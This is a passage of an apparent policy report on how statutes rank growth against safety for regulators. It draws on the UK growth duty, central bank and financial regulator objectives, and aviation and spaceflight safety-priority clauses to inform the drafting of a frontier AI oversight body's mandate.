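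Even the department is unsure which regulators the growth duty covers. It gave the National Audit Office the names of 62 regulators that it believed were under the duty. Ten replied that they were not, and one no longer existed. The department agreed with two of the ten, and the other eight cases were unresolved when the auditors reported. The confusion arises partly because governments have abolished some regulators since 2017 and moved the work of others. If Parliament creates an AI oversight body by transferring functions from an existing regulator, it should state whether the growth duty transfers with them.

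### What difference the duty has made

The National Audit Office surveyed 56 regulators in the summer of 2025, and 71% said they had done something differently because of the growth duty. Of those 40 regulators, 60% had discussed it at board level and 35% had changed their decision-making criteria or internal reporting. Changing a regulatory decision was among the least common answers, but Ofgem, the energy regulator, told the auditors that the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission.

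These are the regulators' own accounts, which the auditors did not check. The auditors also could not tell whether the duty had affected growth, because the Government had not collected the data. Parliament legislated in 2016 to make regulators report on the duty, but ministers did not bring that requirement into force. When the department asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 regulators responded. The duty's wording suggests that it has changed procedures more than outcomes, and the survey is consistent with that. But the survey was about growth, so it cannot show whether the duty has made anyone less safe.

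Regulators also say little about what they would do if safety and growth conflicted. In February 2026 Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom how they would balance protecting the public from AI with the requirement to "prioritise growth" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). His question overstated the law, which then required them only to have regard to growth. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office described its advice service for start-ups and its sandbox, a scheme in which firms test products under supervision. He added that the office did not hesitate to use its powers against harm, and that the two aims "do not need to be in tension". The chair moved on before Ofcom's witness answered.

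Malcolm's answer gives no rule for cases in which the two aims conflict, though he is right that they often agree, and a good advice service may well serve both. The lack of a rule may have mattered little for his office because, as he told the committee, it has no general power to veto a new AI product. The witnesses from Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission were also asked about prior approval, and they did not claim such a power either. A frontier AI regulator that could refuse a release would face the conflict directly.

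### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The Government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill on 13 May 2026. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says it would give a list of leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, a statutory mandate to "prioritise growth without undermining their important core functions". Ministers could issue strategic steers, and regulators would have to report on what they had done. In July, the *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (UK Government, 2026) still called the Bill "upcoming". In September a new Chancellor, John Healey, promised that some of its powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (HM Treasury, 2026).

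Ministers have published only descriptions, and a court would interpret only the clauses that Parliament eventually passed. The descriptions are still worth testing because they show how easily a government can promise both growth and safety without choosing between them. The table applies four of their phrases to the earlier hypothetical AI model, whose full release carried a 1% risk of disaster.

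| The Government's phrase | Most natural decision rule | Result for the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| "continuing to balance this with their core responsibilities" | Balancing | Full release |
| "prioritise growth without undermining" core functions | A threshold, set at whatever counts as undermining | Full release, unless a 1% risk counts as undermining |
| "must continue to prioritise their core duties" | Strict priority, if read literally | Refusal |
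| "actively support economic growth alongside their core responsibilities" | None, because "alongside" does not rank the two | Whatever the regulator prefers |

The first three phrases come from the four pages on the Bill in the King's Speech briefing. A regulator cannot put growth above safety and safety above growth in the same decision, so at least one "prioritise" must mean something weaker than "put first", perhaps only "take seriously".

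"Without undermining" is the closest of these phrases to a ranking. On a generous reading, it sets a safety threshold by forbidding any growth measure that makes the regulator worse at protecting people. The regulator could then use growth only to choose among the remaining options. But "undermine" suggests serious damage, so a regulator that accepts slightly more risk in each of a hundred decisions could say that no single decision undermined safety.

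The briefing refers to regulators' core "objectives", "functions" and "duties" as if they were the same, but if the final clause protects only functions, it will protect much less than one that protects objectives. A regulator could perform its function by carrying out every inspection on time and still fail its safety objective by approving more dangerous sites.

The regulator would also normally decide whether a measure undermined safety. In *Stubbs*, the Lake District case, the park authority judged whether its two purposes conflicted. If courts took the same approach here, they would intervene only when a regulator's view was irrational. The phrase would then stop a regulator from abandoning safety altogether, but it would not settle the close cases in which a ranking is most useful. A drafter could create a ranking by allowing a regulator to promote growth only in ways that do not increase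 a specified risk.

### Steers and sandboxes

Ministers already give regulators steers on what they want from them. By July 2026 the Government had agreed "Growth Goals" with major regulators and put each through a performance review led by a minister. The Health and Safety Executive, for instance, is to publish guidance on how safety law applies to AI and robotics, and to update its rules for hydrogen and fusion. The Bill would make these steers statutory and let ministers define what growth means for each regulator. The new steers would replace the general guidance.

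Guidance under section 110 needs consultation and the approval of both Houses, but the King's Speech briefing mentions neither for steers. If ministers could issue steers alone, a government impatient for regulatory approvals could change a safety regulator's instructions much faster than it can now. The effect would depend on whether the Bill required regulators to consider the steers or to follow them.

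A steer could also make ministers more honest about the trade-off, because a minister who had to write down an acceptable risk of catastrophe from AI would at least be answerable for it. The National Audit Office pointed out that the Government wants regulators to be less averse to risk but has not asked departments how much risk they would accept. For example, looser mortgage lending rules would help more people to buy homes but would also lead to more repossessions. The Commons Public Accounts Committee, which followed up the audit, found in June 2026 that the Treasury and the business department had no "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026). The Committee recommended that steers clarify how much risk is acceptable and acknowledge trade-offs, according to a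 summary by Beyond the Vote (2026).

The Bill's other main power, over sandboxes, would let ministers relax or suspend existing laws, under strict controls, so that firms could test new products in real markets. If a trial succeeded, the Government could quickly make the change permanent. AI is one of the intended uses, through a scheme called the AI Growth Lab. According to the briefing, there would be safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. But as described, the power might also let a minister suspend a law that ranked safety above growth. Legislators who want an AI safety mandate to stay in force would need to exclude it from the sandbox power, or require the oversight body's consent.

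### The critics

Lee Barron, a Labour MP, objects to giving the Health and Safety Executive a growth mandate of any strength, arguing in *We cannot go backwards on health and safety* (2026) that it would distract the Executive from preventing deaths and injuries. The Government wants to reduce "unnecessary risk aversion", but Parliament set the Executive up to identify and limit risks. Barron sees growth as the job of politicians. Trade unions had made a similar complaint about the original duty, according to the TUC's *deregulation bill will cost workers dear*.

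Barron makes a good point about the division of labour. Ministers can pursue growth through taxes, spending and planning law, while a safety regulator may be the only body whose job is to say no. The existing duty already meets the usual objection, which is that someone at the regulator must consider the economic effect of each decision because only the regulator sees it. To justify a stronger duty, the Government would need to show that regulators are considering growth and still making the wrong decisions. Its own auditors found that it lacked the data to judge what the present duty had achieved.

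Other critics want faster growth and doubt that the Bill will deliver it. Chris Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a broader bill on regulators, would rather take duties away. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) expected a stronger growth duty to make little difference, because regulators already have to balance it against so many others. The business department once tried to count the duties on Natural England, the conservation regulator, and gave up at 400. Former chief executives of Ofwat and Ofgem told Carr that they had so many duties they could do whatever they wanted, since one of them would always justify it.

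*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) proposes simpler duties, substantial staff cuts at regulators and a limit on the total cost of regulation. A government can put growth first without a growth duty, because a cap on regulatory costs or a smaller staff would constrain a safety body however its objectives were worded.

If Carr is right, Barron has less reason to worry about the Bill than he thinks, because a regulator with hundreds of duties can find a reason to put safety first. A new AI body with a short statute would have less room to do this. It would have only two or three things to consider, so each would count for more, and a mandate to "prioritise growth" could carry the most weight of anything in the Act.

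### Four ways out

The simplest way to exempt a regulator is for ministers never to list it, because section 108 applies only to regulators listed by order. This protection lasts only as long as ministers want it to. Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat were outside the duty until 2024. The Government laid the order adding them before Parliament on 6 March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Economic Growth* (2024), and it took effect on 21 May. A future minister could add an AI regulator in the same way without amending the Act that created it.

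A minister can also list only some of a body's functions, an option mentioned in the explanatory notes to the 2015 Act. When the duty was extended to Ofcom, for example, it did not cover Ofcom's work under the mergers part of the Enterprise Act 2002. An AI body could have the duty when it advises start-ups but not when it decides whether a model is safe to release. This division is sensible in principle because it lets growth count where the dangers are smaller. In practice, however, if the body wrote its safety standards under a listed function and applied them under an unlisted one, growth could influence the standards and so affect every later decision about release.

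Parliament could instead write the exemption into the body's own statute. Section 109 offers a pattern for this, because it already forbids ministers to list devolved functions. A clause might read:

> Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 does not apply to any function of the oversight body, and an order under section 109 may not specify any such function.

Ministers could not undo this by order. But it might miss the Regulating for Growth Bill, which could put its stronger duty in a new section with a new list. A second sentence would help:

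> No other enactment requiring regulators to consider, promote or prioritise economic growth applies to the oversight body unless it expressly names the body.

No Parliament can bind a later one, so a future Act could still impose a growth duty. The second sentence would make this less likely to happen by accident. A government that wanted to impose the duty would have to name the body in a bill and defend the choice.

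An exemption of this kind removes the regulator's duty to consider growth, but it neither ranks safety above growth nor forbids the regulator to consider growth. If the rest of the statute does not address the matter, the regulator may still have considerable freedom to take growth into account. Ministers can also still press an exempt regulator to support growth. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority are both outside section 108, yet the Government counts them among the key regulators in its growth plan and expects them to deliver pledges and pass performance reviews.

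The remaining way to be exempted is to have a separate growth provision, as those two regulators do. Their statute gives them a secondary objective to support competitiveness and growth. This is in one respect more demanding than section 108, which only requires regulators to have regard to growth, but it ranks below their main objectives. Whether the financial regulators are better protected from growth pressure than the Health and Safety Executive therefore depends on how strictly they must treat growth as secondary. Luke Murphy, a Labour MP, proposed a growth objective for regulators more widely in March 2025, but his bill did not complete its passage, according to Parallel Parliament's *Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill 2024-26*.

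## How do primary and secondary objectives work?

Parliament gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) a "secondary" growth objective. The word "secondary" doesn't settle what a regulator should do when a safer rule would cost the economy money, and there are at least three plausible answers.

Suppose the PRA has to choose between three rules on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. In this invented example, the strictest rule leaves a 0.19% chance each year that a large bank fails. The middle rule leaves a 0.2% chance and lets banks lend £5 billion more. The loosest leaves a 0.5% chance and lets them lend £8 billion more.

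If growth is a tie-breaker, the PRA must choose the strictest rule, because growth counts only between equally safe options and 0.19% is lower than 0.2%. If the primary objective is a filter, the PRA discards every rule that leaves banks unsafe and then chooses the remaining rule that is best for growth. It would pick the middle rule if it considered 0.2% safe enough and 0.5% too dangerous. If growth is a weight, the PRA trades it off against safety, perhaps counting growth for less, and might pick the loosest rule.

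Using growth only as a tie-breaker gives safety strict priority, while giving growth a weight means balancing it against safety. Using safety as a filter resembles setting a safety threshold but favours growth more, because growth alone decides between the options that pass. A regulator that applied the filter literally would accept all the risk the limit allowed in return for a tiny gain in growth.

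### "Subject to that"

Section 11 of the Bank of England Act 1998 gives the Bank two objectives for monetary policy: to "maintain price stability" and, "subject to that, to support the economic policy of Her Majesty's Government", including its aims for growth and employment.

Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, start from the reading that the secondary objective is a tie-breaker. On this reading, the Bank should choose whichever measure would better maintain price stability and, if two would do so equally well, the one that better supports the Government's policy.

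If growth is only a tie-breaker, it can influence more decisions at a central bank than it would at a safety regulator, because price stability has a target that can be hit. The Treasury defines price stability as inflation of 2% and treats 1% as no better than 3%. Several paths for interest rates might return inflation to 2%, and the Bank of England can choose the one that is best for growth. Safety has no such target, so a safety regulator would rarely face a tie.

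The Bank also has more freedom than a tie-breaker implies, because the Act sets no deadline for restoring price stability. If inflation is too high, the Bank can bring it down quickly and cause a sharp recession, or slowly and let prices rise faster for longer. Alistair Darling, then a Treasury minister, told MPs in 1998 that after a violent economic shock the Bank would have to consider growth and employment when choosing the pace. A year later a House of Lords committee objected that the wording seemed to allow no balancing "even in the short term". The committee asked the Chancellor for a definitive statement of what "subject to that" meant, but never got one.

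Since 2011 the Treasury has put more emphasis on reaching the inflation target over the medium term. So the Bank ranks its objectives over several years but trades them off from month to month. This is sensible for inflation, because the Bank can correct a bad year later. It would be dangerous for frontier AI, where a regulator that allowed extra risk this year might be unable to make up for it later.

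The Treasury, not the Bank, decides what price stability means. It does so at least once a year in a published "remit letter", which Parliament does not have to approve. A Chancellor could therefore weaken the primary objective without changing the ranking of the objectives. The Lords committee thought the law limited this power, since a target in the high single figures could not count as price stability. A minister with a similar power to define "acceptable safety" would face a much vaguer limit, because few people would agree on how high a risk of catastrophe can be before the word "acceptable" no longer fits.

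Salib and Ghazaleh also ask whether the secondary objective can justify action by itself. On the narrower view, the Bank considers the Government's policy only while pursuing price stability. They prefer the broader view, that the Bank may use its monetary tools to support government policy even when price stability gives it no reason to act, as long as doing so doesn't conflict with price stability. In 2020 the Treasury took a similar view of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, saying it could pursue its own secondary objective "independently". An AI regulator with a free-standing growth objective could likewise run schemes whose only purpose was to help AI companies. These schemes need not conflict with safety on paper, but they would use staff who could have been testing models.

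The ranking has still had some value. Charles Bean, a former chief economist of the Bank, argued that it helps the Bank resist pressure for lower interest rates when inflation is a concern. Gordon Brown, the Chancellor who introduced the Act, had wanted two equal objectives, but according to his memoirs, lawyers advised that this was too difficult legally. New Zealand did give employment and price stability equal rank in 2019, but a new government reversed the change in 2023.

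### "Without prejudice to"

Article 127(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes price stability the primary objective of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks. "Without prejudice to" that objective, they must support the EU's general economic policies. Brown's original proposal for the Bank of England used the same phrase, but the wording later became "subject to". According to Salib and Ghazaleh, nobody fully explained the change. One MP thought the new wording made growth more clearly subordinate. The lawyers who draft government bills include both phrases in a list of potentially vague words.

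Under both phrases, price stability takes priority in a direct conflict. "Without prejudice to" fits a filter slightly better, because it naturally means that support for the economy must not harm price stability. It does not obviously require the ECB to prefer the measure that best serves price stability.

The EU Court of Justice has had two major opportunities to decide how closely to police the ECB's mandate. *Gauweiler* (2015) concerned a plan to buy the bonds of euro-area governments in financial trouble. The claimants argued that this was economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to member states. The ECB replied that investors' fears about a break-up of the euro were preventing its interest-rate decisions from reaching some countries. The Court accepted that the plan was monetary policy and held that indirect effects on the stability of the euro area did not change that. It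 checked whether the ECB had given adequate reasons and acted proportionately, but on technical questions it allowed the ECB broad discretion and looked only for a manifest error of assessment.

In *Weiss* (2018) the Court took the same approach to a programme under which central banks bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds to raise inflation towards its target. The ECB could foresee that the purchases would make borrowing cheaper for governments, but the Court held that foreseeing and accepting such effects did not turn the programme into economic policy.

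Neither judgment tested the ranking directly, because the ECB said both times that it was pursuing price stability. The Court was deciding the limits of monetary policy, and nobody had shown that the ECB had knowingly sacrificed price stability for growth. But the cases suggest that if a regulator can plausibly describe a decision that helps growth as a way of pursuing its primary objective, a deferential court may never consider the secondary one. For example, an AI regulator might approve a model's release on the ground that wide use would expose its flaws sooner. A court that looks only for manifest errors would struggle to tell whether that was a good safety argument or a pretext.

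In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow *Weiss*, because it found the EU Court's review of proportionality so thin as to be incomprehensible. It required the ECB to show that it had weighed the programme's monetary aim against its economic side effects, such as losses for savers. The dispute subsided after the ECB supplied documents that satisfied the German parliament. The court's demand is hard to reconcile with a strict ranking, since it requires the ECB to partly balance its primary aim against other interests. Legislators who want courts to check a safety regulator's reasoning closely should specify what the courts are checking, or proportionality review could lead to growth being weighed against safety again.

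### "So far as reasonably possible"

The growth objective for financial regulators dates from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The FCA must, "so far as reasonably possible", act in a way that advances competitiveness and growth "as a secondary objective". This duty applies only when the FCA is already acting as its main duty requires. The PRA has a similar duty when it acts "in a way that advances its objectives", which are to keep firms safe and sound and to protect insurance policyholders.

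Growth ranks second because the duty is labelled "secondary" and applies only when the PRA is already advancing a primary objective. The phrase "so far as reasonably possible" does not create the ranking, since the regulators' main duties contain much the same qualification. The condition on when the growth duty applies makes it narrower than the Bank of England's secondary objective, at least on the broader reading of section 11. Salib and Ghazaleh draw the same contrast using the PRA's older secondary objective on competition.

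The wording supports a filter better than a tie-breaker. A rule can "advance" safety without advancing it as far as possible, so the PRA could choose a fairly protective rule over a very protective one because the first was better for growth. It might even have to, because it must advance growth wherever that is reasonably possible.

This filter has two weaknesses. The section gives no baseline for deciding whether a measure advances safety. If the PRA cuts a capital requirement from 14% to 12%, banks are safer than they would be with no requirement but less safe than before the cut. The FCA's condition is also easier to meet than the PRA's, because the FCA's main duty allows it to advance any one of three operational objectives, which include competition as well as consumer protection. On the wording alone, a measure that increased competition and slightly weakened consumer protection could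 pass.

The minister's explanation of the bill is stricter than this. Andrew Griffith told a Commons committee in October 2022 that the growth objectives "do not require or authorise" any action inconsistent with the existing ones, and he called the result "an unambiguous hierarchy" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 24*, 2022). A court would normally consult such a statement only if it found the Act ambiguous, so a drafter should put "does not authorise" in the statute. Even then, a ban on inconsistent action would stop a regulator from acting against safety but would not require it to choose the safest option.

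Griffith also resisted a call from two Conservative MPs for the regulators to "promote" competitiveness and growth. He kept the milder verb "facilitate", which the PRA's competition objective already used. The regulators must pursue this objective "subject to aligning with relevant international standards". This second condition is not very demanding where the international standard is a minimum and the UK's own rules are stricter.

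Some in the industry wanted competitiveness to be a primary objective. The Commons Treasury Committee opposed this because it "would undermine the regulators' ability to deliver on their core functions" (quoted in Insurance Day), but supported a secondary objective for long-term growth (WiredGov's *Treasury Committee publishes Government and regulator responses*). Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, thought equal ranking would force the regulator to trade competitiveness off against the safety of firms, which he called "a bad idea" (Intelligent Insurer's *UK could face dangerous trade-offs in oversight if competitiveness reigned supreme*). His objection assumes that a secondary objective does not involve such a trade-off.

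Professor Kern Alexander, however, told a UK parliamentary committee that policymakers saw secondary objectives as important "to balance the application of regulation". He said these objectives had spread through financial regulation in Europe, the US and Asia over about 30 years. If legislators want that balance, they are asking regulators to weigh the secondary objective against the primary one, but their wording suggests that it only helps choose among options that already meet the primary one.

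The FCA's public account of its objectives is closest to a filter. *Our secondary objective* explains that the FCA must consider how its work towards the primary objectives affects growth, and advance growth as far as it reasonably can. But the strictness of a filter depends on how much risk the regulator lets through, and the FCA has recently shown interest in changing that level.

### The growth objective in use

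The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee examined the objective in a 2025 report, *Growing pains*. It mainly criticised how the regulators worked. It found that they took too long to authorise firms and managers, and that the progress they reported did not seem to match what firms had experienced. It wanted supervisors to better understand the businesses they supervised and to change posts less often. It also asked the FCA to remove duplicate rules and clear up uncertainty about the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

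Many of these complaints have little to do with the ranking. Losing an application in a queue for two months makes nobody safer, and a supervisor who understands banking is better at both spotting danger and approving good ideas. A secondary objective can be useful here because it gives managers a reason to fix delays without requiring them to accept more risk.

The FCA replied in September 2025 that work on most of the recommendations was already under way or complete. It had decided more than 99% of applications within the statutory deadlines, and half of new firms' applications within four months. It promised faster voluntary targets, a "concierge" service for foreign investors, and work with the Government towards cutting firms' administrative costs by 25%. It had also withdrawn 92 old letters to chief executives. It declined to review separately how it deployed its supervisors, because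 it was already changing its approach to supervision.

Parts of the reply did concern risk. The FCA planned to supervise firms less intensively if they were "demonstrably seeking to do the right thing", and said that the Consumer Duty allowed it to be "more risk permissive". It asked for an open discussion, particularly with the Government and Parliament, of how much risk the whole financial system should accept, "including metrics". That request is honest, and better than loosening rules one at a time while denying that anyone will be worse off. It also shows that ranking the objectives has not settled how much protection is enough. If the FCA accepts more risk because growth is valuable, growth has helped to decide how much protection is enough, and the result can be hard to distinguish from balancing protection against growth.

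The PRA replied to the committee in August 2025, and Woods (2026) sent a further update in June 2026. The committee was less satisfied with the Treasury. It welcomed the Government's first steps but challenged the Treasury's reply in October 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report* (2025).

When the Lords debated the report in March 2026, Baroness Kramer made a more basic criticism. She had heard evidence from people who caused the financial crash or manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate. She said their two core motives were to outperform international competitors and to make higher profits, which looked "very much like" the new objective (Parallel Parliament, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate*, 2026). She was warning about incentives, and her comparison isn't evidence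 that the objective has caused harm. Regulators, unlike those bankers, have a statutory duty to put the safety of the system first. But the comparison does explain why some people distrust even a subordinate growth objective, since a regulator that wants its industry to succeed abroad may start to judge risks as the industry does.

The financial services bill announced in 2026 does not appear to change the ranking. None of the measures in the Enhancing Financial Services Bill that the Prime Minister's Office listed in its May briefing altered the growth objective. The bill would halve the burden of the regime that makes senior people in financial firms personally accountable. It would also update the law on ring-fencing, which makes major banks separate their UK retail business from investment banking. The Government promised to cut administrative burdens without compromising core protections.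 If the changes did compromise those protections, the ranking would not prevent it, because the ranking binds the regulators and the changes would come from Parliament.

### Measured growth and unmeasured safety

A secondary objective might also displace a primary one without anyone deciding that it should. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard model of this problem in 1991. In a simple version, a worker divides limited effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, only extra time on that task earns more money, so the worker neglects the other. A bigger bonus makes the neglect worse. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary, provided the worker is willing to do some of both tasks without a bonus.

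Regulators rarely earn bonuses for growth, but praise, budgets and the prospect of criticism at a committee hearing can also encourage them to favour it. The FCA publishes detailed figures on how many days its authorisations take, and in 2025 it committed to publishing its performance against its new, faster targets from January 2026. Nobody can publish the number of frauds that a careful check prevented, and a badly run firm may take years to collapse. An official with a spare hour may therefore have more reason to spend it improving a figure that ministers will see than asking one more question about an application that is probably fine.

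Section 26 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* added to this pressure by requiring each regulator to report twice to the Treasury on how it had advanced the growth objective. The FCA's second report was its *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report 2024/25* (2025). The Treasury can also recommend how the FCA should carry out its growth duty. A regulator could therefore obey the statutory ranking in every formal decision and still move its best staff to work on the secondary objective.

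Growth is also hard to measure. Lord Vaux said in the March debate that growth of the financial industry is a reasonably clear idea, but that the objective becomes "rather less clear" when it extends to the whole economy (Parallel Parliament). He was looking forward to real metrics for the concierge service. The likely danger is that regulators will concentrate on what they can count, such as approval times, which may do little for growth or safety.

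Defenders of growth objectives reasonably reply that regulators already have a strong incentive to be cautious. When a regulator approves a bank that fails, everyone sees the failure and can blame the regulator, but almost nobody notices when it rejects a bank that would have served customers well. On this view, avoiding caution that needlessly limits growth is the unmeasured task, and reports on growth correct an existing bias. Regulators also have to report each year on their main objectives, not only on growth. A regulator can speed up approvals without taking time from safety checks if it hires more staff or stops doing pointless work.

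Which side is right depends on how often failures happen and how soon people see them. Where accidents are frequent, a regulator that neglects safety soon finds out, and fear of blame gives it a real reason to be careful. With frontier AI, a regulator could approve many dangerous models over several years before one caused a disaster, and until then its records would show quick decisions and no harm. The objection is therefore stronger for AI than for ordinary consumer finance. But it is still an inference from a theoretical model, and the official replies to the Lords committee do not show whether the growth objective has made financial regulators less careful.

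Holmström and Milgrom argued that an employer can give easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, so that rewards for one do not draw effort from the other. Similarly, a government could leave the promotion of AI to a department and give the oversight body no growth targets. If it wants one body to do both, it could at least require that body to report on the primary objective as often and as publicly as on growth. The Bank of England's arrangements are a useful precedent. When inflation is more than one percentage point from its target, the Governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why this happened and how the Bank will correct it. A safety regulator could publish a similar letter whenever an AI model it had approved turned out to be more dangerous than it had estimated.

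## What do safety-priority clauses say, and have courts enforced them?

Financial regulators could read the word "secondary" in their growth objective in at least three ways. Several transport and space statutes explicitly put safety before the regulator's other aims. These safety-priority clauses are the nearest existing models for a frontier AI mandate, because most of them apply to bodies that license dangerous machines and must also consider the industry that runs them. Judges treat the clauses as binding, but in the leading cases from Britain, Australia and the United States, no regulator lost for putting something else above safety.

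### Air traffic and spaceflight in the UK

Section 70 of the *Transport Act 2000* covers the air navigation functions of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which include deciding who may fly through which airspace. The CAA must maintain "a high standard of safety in the provision of air traffic services", and this duty has "priority over the application of subsections (2) and (3)". Subsection (2) lists seven lower-priority duties, including securing the most efficient use of airspace, satisfying aircraft owners and operators, and taking account of environmental guidance and of national security. If these duties conflict with one another, the CAA must apply them in the way it thinks reasonable under subsection (3).

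This clause requires the CAA to secure a high standard of safety before it balances other considerations. Once it has done so, it does not have to choose a slightly safer design over a much more efficient one. The Act does not define "high", so the CAA has to judge what standard is high enough.

Section 2 of the *Transport Act 2000* uses the same formula for the CAA's supervision of companies licensed to provide air traffic services. Here safety comes closer to conflicting with growth, because the CAA's lower duties include promoting efficiency and ensuring that licence holders do not find it "unduly difficult to finance" their work. Under the Act, a company short of money therefore cannot use its finances to justify falling below a high standard of safety, but it could still cite them against a precaution that went beyond that standard.

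Both sections give safety priority only over the duties they list. Neither lists the CAA's duty to impose "the minimum restrictions" on air traffic providers that are consistent with its functions. This omission probably does little harm, since a restriction that the CAA needs for safety is consistent with its functions. Duties in other Acts are a bigger problem. Neither section lists the CAA's growth duty, though that duty is too weak to excuse a failure to maintain a high standard of safety. But if the Regulating for Growth Bill told the CAA to "prioritise growth", a court might have to decide which priority Parliament meant to prevail. A drafter could avoid much of this argument by giving safety priority over "any other duty, whenever imposed".

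The safety duty in section 70 governs individual decisions as well as general policy. The CAA's *Legislative framework to airspace change* accepts that it applies whenever the CAA decides whether to approve a change to airspace. Sections 1 and 2 of the *Transport Act 2000* place the same safety duty on the Secretary of State and the CAA respectively. Section 70, however, mentions only the CAA, and the Secretary of State can now "call in" some airspace proposals and decide them personally. On its wording, section 70 would not require the Secretary of State to put safety first in those decisions. A statute that let ministers take over decisions about AI models would need to require them to put safety first too.

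Official guidance can also obscure a clear statutory ranking. The UK government's *Air Navigation Guidance 2026* describes an "overriding need" to maintain a high standard of safety, then adds that the CAA "must balance these factors". But section 70 calls for balancing only among the duties ranked below safety. The guidance cannot change this, because ministers issued it under subsection (2), which ranks below safety. Still, staff who rely on the guidance alone could easily apply the wrong rule. The Government announced a Civil Aviation Bill in 2026, so anyone copying these sections should check whether the final Act amends them.

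The *Space Industry Act 2018* has a similar structure but a looser safety duty. The regulator must exercise its spaceflight functions "with a view to securing public safety", and this duty has priority over a list that includes the requirements of spaceflight companies. "With a view to" describes an aim, so a regulator that aimed at public safety and failed would have a better defence than under section 70. The Act also doesn't set a standard of safety, such as "high", which makes it harder to tell when the regulator has done enough for safety and can turn to its lower-priority duties.

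The Act gives priority to "public safety", which it defines as the health and safety of members of the public and the safety of their property. The interests of people aboard a spacecraft are in the lower-priority list, and ministers can make regulations that exclude anyone "voluntarily in close proximity to a source of danger". Parliament seems to have thought that people who choose to ride a rocket can accept risks that people living under its flight path should not have to. The drafters of an AI statute would also have to decide whom "the public" includes. If it excluded customers who had accepted a developer's terms, the clause might fail to protect the people most exposed to the model.

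### Australia's "most important consideration"

Under section 9A(1) of Australia's Civil Aviation Act 1988, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) "must regard the safety of air navigation as the most important consideration" whenever it exercises its powers or performs its functions, from writing national standards to cancelling one pilot's licence. The clause doesn't list the considerations that safety outranks, so it covers all of them, including any that legislators did not foresee.

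However, the clause governs how CASA weighs safety and does not require any particular result. "The most important consideration" is stronger than "a primary consideration", the wording in *ZH*, but a regulator could still argue that other considerations together outweighed safety.

Some people in Australian aviation thought the clause made CASA indifferent to cost. In April 2018 Dick Smith, a former CASA chairman, gave a speech on the "destruction" of general aviation, which includes most small aircraft, and asked Parliament to make CASA consider the cost of its actions. According to Ayoub's *Bills Digest No. 10, 2019–20*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament, an industry summit backed a similar change that July, and the Government's first bill passed the lower house unopposed but ran out of time before an election.

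A second bill became the *Civil Aviation Amendment Act 2019*. When CASA develops safety standards, it must now "consider the economic and cost impact" on individuals, businesses and the community, and take into account the different risks in different parts of the industry. These duties are "subject to subsection (1)", so safety is still the most important consideration. As Ayoub points out, they also apply only to making standards, not to CASA's other powers. A pilot about to lose a licence therefore cannot rely on them.

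The House of Representatives' *Civil Aviation Amendment Bill 2019 Explanatory Memorandum* said the change wrote existing practice into law, which seems fair. CASA's published philosophy already required it to consider cost and to be open to reasonable alternatives that "do not unacceptably compromise safety". The word "unacceptably" implies that CASA could accept some compromise, so in practice it read a clause about how much weight to give safety as something close to a minimum level of safety.

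### The American and European clauses

Four American transport agencies, which regulate aviation, railways, trucks and buses, and pipelines and hazardous materials, have clauses that call safety the "highest priority". Congress required each agency only to "consider" safety the highest priority, which weakens a phrase that sounds stronger than anything in the British Acts. The aviation clause ranks security equally with safety. None of the four clauses sets a required level of safety or lists what safety outranks, and a separate statute requires the trucking agency to consider costs and benefits when it writes safety rules.

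The EU's aviation safety regulation, Regulation 2018/1139, makes a high and uniform level of safety its principal objective. Its other aims include free movement and cost-efficiency, and it requires measures to be proportionate to the risk of each activity. It has no express rule for conflicts between safety and the other aims, so "principal" leaves much the same uncertainty as "primary" does in financial regulation.

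| Clause | What safety outranks | Where it applies | What happens once safety is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK air traffic | The listed duties | Individual decisions and policy | The regulator balances the lower duties |
| UK spaceflight | The listed duties | Individual decisions and policy | The same, but the Act sets no standard to satisfy |
| Australian aviation | Every other consideration | Individual decisions and policy | Other considerations may affect the decision |
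| US "highest priority" clauses | Not specified | The agency's duties generally; in aviation, its safety functions | The clauses give no rule |
| EU aviation | The regulation's further aims | Mainly the making of rules | Measures must be proportionate to risk |

### The gliders at Lasham

The main British case on section 70 is the High Court's *Lasham Gliding Society Ltd v Civil Aviation Authority* (2019). Farnborough Airport, which handles business jets, wanted controls on the surrounding airspace, much of which pilots could use without permission. The controls would make the jets' routes more predictable and let air traffic controllers see who was nearby. The gliding society, which can have 70 to 80 gliders in the air in a busy hour, feared that many light aircraft would avoid the controlled area by crowding through a gap above its airfield, where they might collide with its gliders.

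The airport estimated that five to seven extra aircraft an hour would use the gap. The society put the figure at 27 or 28, which it said would make a collision there nearly ten times as likely. The CAA did not analyse the numbers in detail itself. One of its managers told the court that the airport had to persuade the CAA with acceptable evidence, and that the airport's estimate matched what his team had seen in Farnborough's control room. The CAA accepted that bottlenecks could form, but thought that good airmanship, enough controllers and fair access to the controlled area would keep the risk down. It approved a modified version of the plan in July 2018.

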